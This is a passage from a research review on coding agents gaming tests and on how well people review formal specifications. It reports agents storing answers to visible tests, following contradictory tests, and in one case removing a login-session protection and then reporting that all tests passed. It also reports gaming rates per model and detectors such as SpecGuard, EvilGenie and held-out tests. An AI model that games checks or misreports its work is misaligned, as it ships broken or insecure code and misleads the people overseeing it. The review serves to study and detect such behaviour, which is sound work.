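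Averaged over the models, feedback after failed submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the gaming rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Many coding tools also run the tests repeatedly and return the failures to the agent, which is the condition that had more gaming.

### SpecGuard: finding the contradiction first

A reporting option relies on the agent to notice a contradiction and admit it. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, instead look for contradictions before a coding agent starts. In one of their cases, the request was for Django to write years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test expects "001". SpecGuard handles this in four steps:

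1. One agent reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can run. Here, the specification adds zeros in front of a year until it has four digits.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging them. Here, one test demands "001" for year 1.
3. A third agent works out which input each test gives to the specification.
4. Lean runs the specification on those inputs. For year 1 it produces "0001", so Lean can certify that the specification fails the test, and that any program that agrees with the specification must fail it too.

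The agent in step 1 doesn't see the tests because it might copy their mistake into the specification. The certificate shows only that the two Lean versions disagree, and either could be a bad translation. An expert read 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful to both the request and the tests. In one of the others, the third agent's code reported a conflict regardless of what the test required. The verdict happened to be right, but the proof established nothing about the test, much like a proof of a vacuous specification.

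The researchers tried SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks, altered as in ImpossibleBench, and compared it with a model judge that could read the code and run the tests. The judge gave five verdicts per task, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Sol in this experiment.

| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the contradiction | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Found it and produced a Lean certificate | 51.1% | – |
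| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Missed it and called the task consistent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

SpecGuard didn't find more contradictions than the judge in this comparison, but it usually reported uncertainty where the judge wrongly cleared the task. Other models did better, and Claude Fable 5 found 72.8% of the contradictions.

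The usefulness of inconclusive verdicts depends on how a team handles them. If it holds back every task with a conflict or an inconclusive verdict, it stops about 92% of the contradictory tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones. Some inconclusive verdicts are correct, because 51 of the 349 altered tests (about one in seven) check behavior that the request doesn't mention. These tests are wrong but don't strictly contradict the request. In one case, the request is about stacking matrices, while the altered test is about multiplying them.

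Most of the audited errors came from step 3, where the system matches each test to the specification. Showing SpecGuard both the old and new versions of a test made the matching easier and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate from 57.0% to 73.9%. This setup is realistic for checking changes to a project, because both versions are available whenever someone edits an existing test.

SpecGuard also ran on 22 real conflicts reported on GitHub in 2026. It identified nine, eight of them with certificates, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. It always treats the description as correct, but in a real project the test may reflect a newer decision. A certificate then correctly shows a conflict, but somebody still has to decide whether to change the description or the test.

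An undetected conflict between a request and its tests can lead to a security flaw as well as a wrong answer. In one altered task, the request required the agent to keep a step that protects users' login sessions from hijacking. The agent removed the step to satisfy the altered test, then reported that all tests passed.

### SpecBench: features that work only separately

Impossible tasks reveal how agents respond to a contradiction, but most requests can be met honestly. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 large tasks that can be, from a program that reads the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Each comes with a written specification and a reference solution that passes every test. Agents can see tests of single features, and the held-out tests combine those features. The held-out tests add no new requirements, and the specification says that people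 will use the features together. The measure is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The visible tests check separately whether it can combine two tables, collect rows into groups and filter those groups. A held-out query might combine a table of employees with a table of departments and then group the result by a column from the departments table. One agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from combining tables. Its database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

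Three programs for another task, a compiler for the C language, show what the gap can and can't measure:

| C compiler | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The top program looks up saved outputs instead of compiling. The agent had produced those outputs by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The earlier version was a real but incomplete compiler. Its gap is smaller than the supervised compiler's, even though the supervised compiler passes almost twice as many held-out tests. The gap doesn't measure quality, since a program that fails every test has a gap of 0.

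Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks had larger gaps than some large ones.

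### Gaming or honest failure?

Zhao and colleagues call this measure the "reward hacking gap" and say that a positive gap reflects gaming. Much of their evidence fits the simpler explanation that agents can build the separate features but not a coherent system.

Weaker models had larger gaps, which could mean that they game tests more or that they are worse at design. When the researchers read some of the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Programs with features that didn't work together were much more common, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent isn't deliberately gaming the tests in those cases.

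Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents were neglecting combinations only because nothing tested them, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that some combinations are simply hard to implement.

The supervised compiler is the clearest example of a gap that arose without gaming, because its developers never used SpecBench's tests. They had checked it with over 900 C programs from a standard collection. The compiler passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs. Nearly all its failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The developers' checks missed this fault because the collection tests whether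 a compiler handles valid programs correctly.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how gaming emerges in training, points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. Such a gap does show that the visible tests were too weak to be the only check on the work. The agent's motives make little difference to someone who has just accepted the database, but they affect the remedy, because stricter instructions and read-only tests can't help an agent that doesn't know how to make the features work together.

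Automatic selection can also produce gaming even if agents rarely attempt it. In the compiler run, a search program generated many versions and kept the one with the best visible score, so it replaced the genuine compiler, which scored 53%, with the stored answers, which scored 97%. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to their paper measured a similar effect with programs for graphics chips. Agents tried to make each program run faster on its own, and a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks that improved only on the visible measure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100, so more searching didn't fix the problem. Some of those changes may have been honest attempts that didn't help.

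### Held-out tests and model judges

Gabor and colleagues compared ways of detecting gaming directly. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, has 154 contest problems, most of them solvable. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let agents read and edit the rest. They ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and read every suspicious submission themselves.

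If held-out tests were a good detector, a program that passes the visible tests and fails a held-out one should be a case of gaming. Of the 14 such programs, only half were:

| What the researchers found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Gaming | 7 |
| A shortcut that works for some inputs | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's shortcuts, which passed every test without solving the problem in general. GPT-5 judged the submissions by reading each problem and program. On the clearly worded problems, it caught every known case of gaming or shortcuts and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests therefore added very little to GPT-5's verdicts.

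That conclusion may not carry over to larger projects. EvilGenie's comparison of judges included only 12 cases of gaming or shortcuts, all in short programs, and the researchers couldn't read every program that no detector had flagged. Zhong and colleagues had judges look for gaming in the records of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The judges detected 86–89% of the gaming on contest problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case that a judge missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop using an outdated name for a database setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer that name. The agent followed the test, explaining that this kept the program compatible with older code, and the judge accepted the explanation. It isn't clear whether the agent was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

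EvilGenie's held-out tests were a random sample from the same set as the visible ones, so a program that handled one group would usually handle the other, whereas SpecBench's were designed to check something the visible tests didn't. A gate would therefore probably work better if it held out tests of how the parts work together, rather than a few more tests of the same kind.

EvilGenie also shows how a check that is too strict can encourage gaming. On nine of the problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contained mistakes. The share of submissions with stored answers was far higher there:

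| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 0% | 22.2% |

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the direction of the result is plausible because an agent whose correct program keeps failing the tests has few honest options.

### Do better models game less?

The studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models game tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did on impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all the models they tested, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming declined as capability increased.

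Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. On an impossible task, an agent passes the tests only if its trick works, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. Models also gamed the altered versions of easy SWE-bench tasks more often than those of hard ones, possibly because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. On solvable tasks, greater capability reduces gaming, because a model that can do the work has less need for a shortcut. Gabor and colleagues caution that a decline in gaming on a fixed set of problems may only mean that models now game the tests on harder ones. SpecBench's gap also includes honest failures, which become rarer as models improve.

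Capability also explains little of the difference between developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are both strong recent models, but on Ozer and Nti's tasks GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 86% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest gaming rate of any publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the gamed runs.

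*CheatBench* (2026) found that current models still often game tasks in areas including mathematical research, office work and coding. It warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat planted in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, never gamed Ozer and Nti's 20 small tasks but gamed more than a fifth of the impossible contest problems.

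## How well people review formal checks

Read-only files and hidden tests can protect a check from an agent, but someone still has to notice if the check was wrong from the start. Lahiri lists designing this kind of review as an open research problem. The review works only if people can read a formal check and work out what it allows.

Researchers have often assumed that people can review formal checks. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of languages for describing the order and timing of events. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

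### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, including volunteers from the general public and members of formal methods research groups. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, where `F[0,20](at_flag)` means a robot is at the flag at some moment between times 0 and 20. With `G` instead of `F`, the robot would have to be there the whole time.

Participants first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications for a blue team's plans in a game of capture the flag. To win, a blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots. There were three possible answers:

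- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses. In other words, it is too weak.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that were too weak. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires the robot to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. People can easily picture a robot fetching the flag and returning. But a robot that loses because it starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the specification.

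Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although errors rose slightly with complexity and the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

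People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people most familiar with them were very confident whether or not they were right.

Earlier studies that Siu and colleagues review suggest that a course isn't enough to teach people to read formal specifications accurately. Among computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, years of experience predicted accurate reading better than the type of training did. In one class, students interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time but logical implications only 79%.

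The game was unfamiliar and required participants to think about every possible plan, so a shop manager might do much better than 45% on a refund rule. The bias towards approval is more worrying. Siu and colleagues found signs of it again when they reanalyzed data from people who all had some training in temporal logic.

### A short formula and two misreadings

Those data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). Two of the researchers had attended a research talk that opened with an introduction to linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events without exact times. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

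Researchers first surveyed 90 students to find likely misconceptions, then tested three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which is a reason to have models write checks and people review them. But these formulas were only a few symbols long, and even the researchers misread about one in seven.

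The operator `U`, for "until", caused many of the mistakes. Imagine a photographer who keeps picture files locked until customers pay, and a check that reads:

```
locked U paid
```

The formula requires the customer to pay eventually, and the file to be locked at every moment before that. It doesn't restrict what happens afterwards.

| What happens | "The file stays locked until the customer pays" | `locked U paid` |
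|---|---|---|
| The customer pays and the file unlocks | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The customer never pays and the file stays locked | Satisfied | Violated |
| The customer pays and the file stays locked anyway | Violated, as most people would understand it | Satisfied |

Used as a gate, this check wrongly rejects a case where the customer never pays and wrongly accepts one where the customer pays and gets nothing. A reviewer who assumes it means the same as the English sentence will miss both faults. About half of the 57 students wrongly thought that the second condition need not ever happen. In 15 translations, students assumed that the first condition must end when the second begins.

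People also read an "always" into formulas that lacked one. The formula `Red => X(X(X(Red)))`, in which `X` means "in the next step", applies only to the starting moment. If a light is red then, it must be red three steps later. Several participants thought the formula applied at every moment, which would require `G`, "always", around the whole formula. Leaving out a `G` was also the most common mistake in writing formulas. If a model makes that mistake, the check covers only the starting moment, and a reader who assumes the "always" is there will approve it.

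Replacing symbols with words can create new misunderstandings. One group of students used a language that writes `X` as `after`, and the word's everyday meaning misled some of them. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` for a later group, which seemed to help.

### Ratings of specifications by AI

More recently, researchers have asked people about specifications that models wrote. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs. In the study, 17 master's and doctoral students, all trained in the specification language, reviewed 70 specifications for 14 functions. Each function had a handwritten reference specification and one from each of four systems, and the students didn't know which was which. The students rated each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured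 what the program was meant to do.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Handwritten reference | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The students clearly preferred the bottom three sources in the table to AutoSpec and Preguss, but the differences among those three were not significant.

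These ratings don't show that the students could have found an error. Someone could reasonably give a 4 to the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, because its one requirement is true and useful. The experts who labeled incomplete Dafny specifications "strong" missed faults of this kind. To measure detection, researchers have to include specifications they know are wrong, ask for a verdict on each, and count the misses and false alarms. Siu and colleagues' experiment did this, but the SpecSyn study didn't.

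The students' ratings didn't show a difference between SpecSyn and SpecGen, but an automatic comparison did. On the full benchmark of 50 programs, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, SpecSyn's specifications covered 76% of the statements in the reference specifications and SpecGen's covered 60%. The gap may have been smaller on the 14 rated functions, because the researchers chose only functions for which every system had produced a specification. The students also saw the code next to each specification, so a specification that accurately described a bug might have looked right to them.

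Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, measured how well people write specifications with help. They gave seven master's students a total of 42 tasks in Dafny. With an assistant that generated the specifications and proof hints, the students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks and took 6.2 minutes on average. Without it, they succeeded on 42.1% and took 11.1 minutes. Each task came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, so the students never had to judge for themselves whether a specification was right.

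Older models didn't necessarily help people even with writing specifications. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from 2023 and 2024 in which 16 undergraduates wrote one specification without ChatGPT and another with it. The specifications written with ChatGPT were no more correct than those written without it. Students who trusted ChatGPT less tended to write better specifications, though with 16 people this could easily be a coincidence.

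### Four aids and one missing clause

If people can't reliably judge a formula by reading it, they may do better with something else to look at. A small example comes from the documentation of a review tool, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*. The function `clamp` should force a number `x` into the range from `lo` to `hi`. In simplified notation, its contract is:

```
requires lo <= hi
ensures  lo <= result && result <= hi
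```

For the range from 0 to 100, `clamp` should turn 150 into 100 and leave 40 as it is. But the contract would let it turn both into 7, because nothing connects the result to `x`. Four aids would show a reviewer different things:

| Aid | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Examples | For 40, with limits 0 and 100, the contract accepts 7 |
| Back-translation | "If `lo` is at most `hi`, the result is a number from `lo` to `hi`" |
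| Altered code | A version that always returns `lo` still meets the contract |
| Shortening | The same two lines, because the procedure finds nothing to remove |

None of the studies discussed here tested whether these aids help people without programming experience spot a wrong check. Apart from TiCoder's study of 15 programmers, the evidence comes mostly from models and verifiers.

### Examples that should pass or fail

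An example lets people judge a result instead of a formula. Faria and colleagues use examples to test specifications automatically. One of their functions searches an array for a value and returns a position where it occurs, or -1 if it doesn't. In [3,2,1,3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and the request allows either. Dafny then tries to prove statements about the result, using only the specification and ignoring the function's code:

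| Statement | Should Dafny be able to prove it? | If not as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 0 or 3 | Yes | The postcondition is too weak |
| The result is 0 | No | The postcondition is too strict |

In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that required the function to return the first position. The function did so, and Dafny accepted the program. But the postcondition would have rejected an equally good program that searches from the end. The problem was revealed because Dafny could prove that the result is 0.

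The researchers compared generated specifications for 110 programs with experts' versions and found that 106 were logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strict and three lacked a precondition, such as a requirement that an array not be empty. Adding statements that should fail led Claude to correct all four.

Examples can't reveal a fault that appears only in situations nobody thought to include. If 3 occurred only once in the example array, a postcondition that wrongly required the position of its first occurrence would look correct.

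They might also prevent some misreadings of temporal logic. Several of Greenman and colleagues' participants thought that this formula makes a red light blink forever:

```
G(Red => (X(not Red) and X(X(Red))))
```

It also accepts a light that never comes on, because the rule applies only when the light is red. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided the mistake if they had also been required to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing examples next to specifications. Neither team tested the idea.

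### Back-translation without seeing the request

A company called Midspiral offers an open tool, claimcheck, for testing whether a Dafny lemma, a statement that Dafny can prove, matches a requirement in ordinary language. According to Fernanda, in *New open tool*, a colleague built it for a hackathon. Its documentation, Socket's *claimcheck*, describes the default procedure:

1. A person or an agent writes the lemma and says which requirement it covers.
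2. One model translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement.
3. Another model compares the translation with the requirement and either confirms or disputes the match.

For `clamp`, the requirement is to force `x` into the range from `lo` to `hi`. The translation says only that the result is a number in that range, so the comparison reveals that `x` is missing. A model that had seen the requirement might have written "the result is `x`, limited to the range", supplying the missing connection just as a human reader might. Three more lines repair the contract:

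```
ensures x < lo ==> result == lo
ensures x > hi ==> result == hi
ensures lo <= x && x <= hi ==> result == x
```

A new translation, which matches the requirement, would be "If `x` is below the range, the result is the lower limit. If it is above the range, the result is the upper limit. Otherwise the result is `x`."

The developers tested claimcheck on 36 requirement-lemma pairs. They had deliberately made eight of the lemmas bad, for instance by weakening them or making them always true.

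| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate models, as above | 104 of 108, over three runs |
| One model, told to translate the lemma before comparing | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Code, shown everything at once | 25 of 36 |

Claude Code did worse than if it had approved every pair, which would have scored 28 of 36. The default method made four errors, but Socket's page doesn't specify whether it confirmed bad lemmas or disputed good ones. If all four were bad lemmas, it missed a sixth of the bad ones. The methods also differed in their prompts and in how many lemmas they handled per request, so hiding the requirement may not explain the whole difference in results.

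The translator may not be fully blind, either. The name of one lemma in the documentation, `CounterNonNegative`, reveals its requirement that a counter never be negative. It would be sensible to replace such names with neutral ones before translation.

A fluent translation can also hide a fault in the check. If a model translates `locked U paid` as "the file stays locked until the customer pays", comparing that with the written requirement will probably reveal nothing wrong. A more useful translation would make clear that the formula requires payment to happen: "The customer pays at some point, and the file is locked at every moment before then." If the written requirement itself misstates what the user wants, the check will be wrong even when the translation matches the requirement perfectly.

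No people took part in claimcheck's benchmark. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, English versions of the formulas didn't make people more accurate, so a back-translation may not help much by itself. It could still help if people compare it with their own request, or choose between two versions, as in Kiro's questions. Siu and colleagues also suggest having people choose among several specifications, because this might counter the tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

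### Altered code

Breaking the program on purpose is another way to find out what a check misses. SpecSyn makes altered copies of the program, for example by changing an operator or deleting a statement, and uses a verifier to test each copy against the specification. The score is the share of copies that fail verification. This is similar to Lahiri's measure of strength, but it uses altered programs instead of altered outputs.

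If the score is below 75%, the model is given one of the altered copies that passed and tries to add a condition that rules it out. This can repeat for up to five rounds. Some alterations don't change what a program does, so Ma and colleagues excluded 35 of the original 188 kinds of alteration and discarded any copy that compiled to exactly the same machine code as the original program.

Without the stage that uses altered code, the share of reference statements that SpecSyn covered fell from 76% to 63%. More of its specifications were also wrong, which suggests that the experiment disabled some error repair too, so the altered code may not explain the whole difference.

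A person could also review the copies that pass. They would probably find it easier to decide whether a `clamp` that always returns `lo` is acceptable than to notice that `x` is missing from a formula, but the SpecSyn study didn't test this.

The score can't show that a check is too strict, and excessive strictness may even raise it. For example, an altered copy of Faria and colleagues' search function might return the last position instead of the first. The copy still meets the request, but a specification that requires the first position rejects it and scores higher. A similar problem arises when the original function has a bug, because a copy that happens to fix the bug counts as one that the specification should reject.

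### Shorter specifications

Models tend to keep adding lines as they repair failed proofs. In Faria and colleagues' experiments, the verified programs were on average 63.2% longer than the experts' versions. An automatic procedure then removed one piece at a time, ran Dafny again, and kept each removal only if the proof still worked and took no longer to check. This reduced the excess to 10.6%.

That leaves less to read, but many of the extra lines were proof hints, which someone reviewing only the specification could have skipped. It's also unclear how much a shorter text helps people find errors, since length made no significant difference in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

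Shortening a contract can't reveal a missing clause, and it could remove one that matters. In the repaired `clamp` contract, the original `ensures` line is redundant and can be removed harmlessly. But if the only tests check that the result is between `lo` and `hi`, Dafny would also accept a version that keeps that line and drops the three that mention `x`. Faria and colleagues' tests were thorough enough that this wasn't a problem in their experiment, but with weaker tests, shortening could undo the repair.
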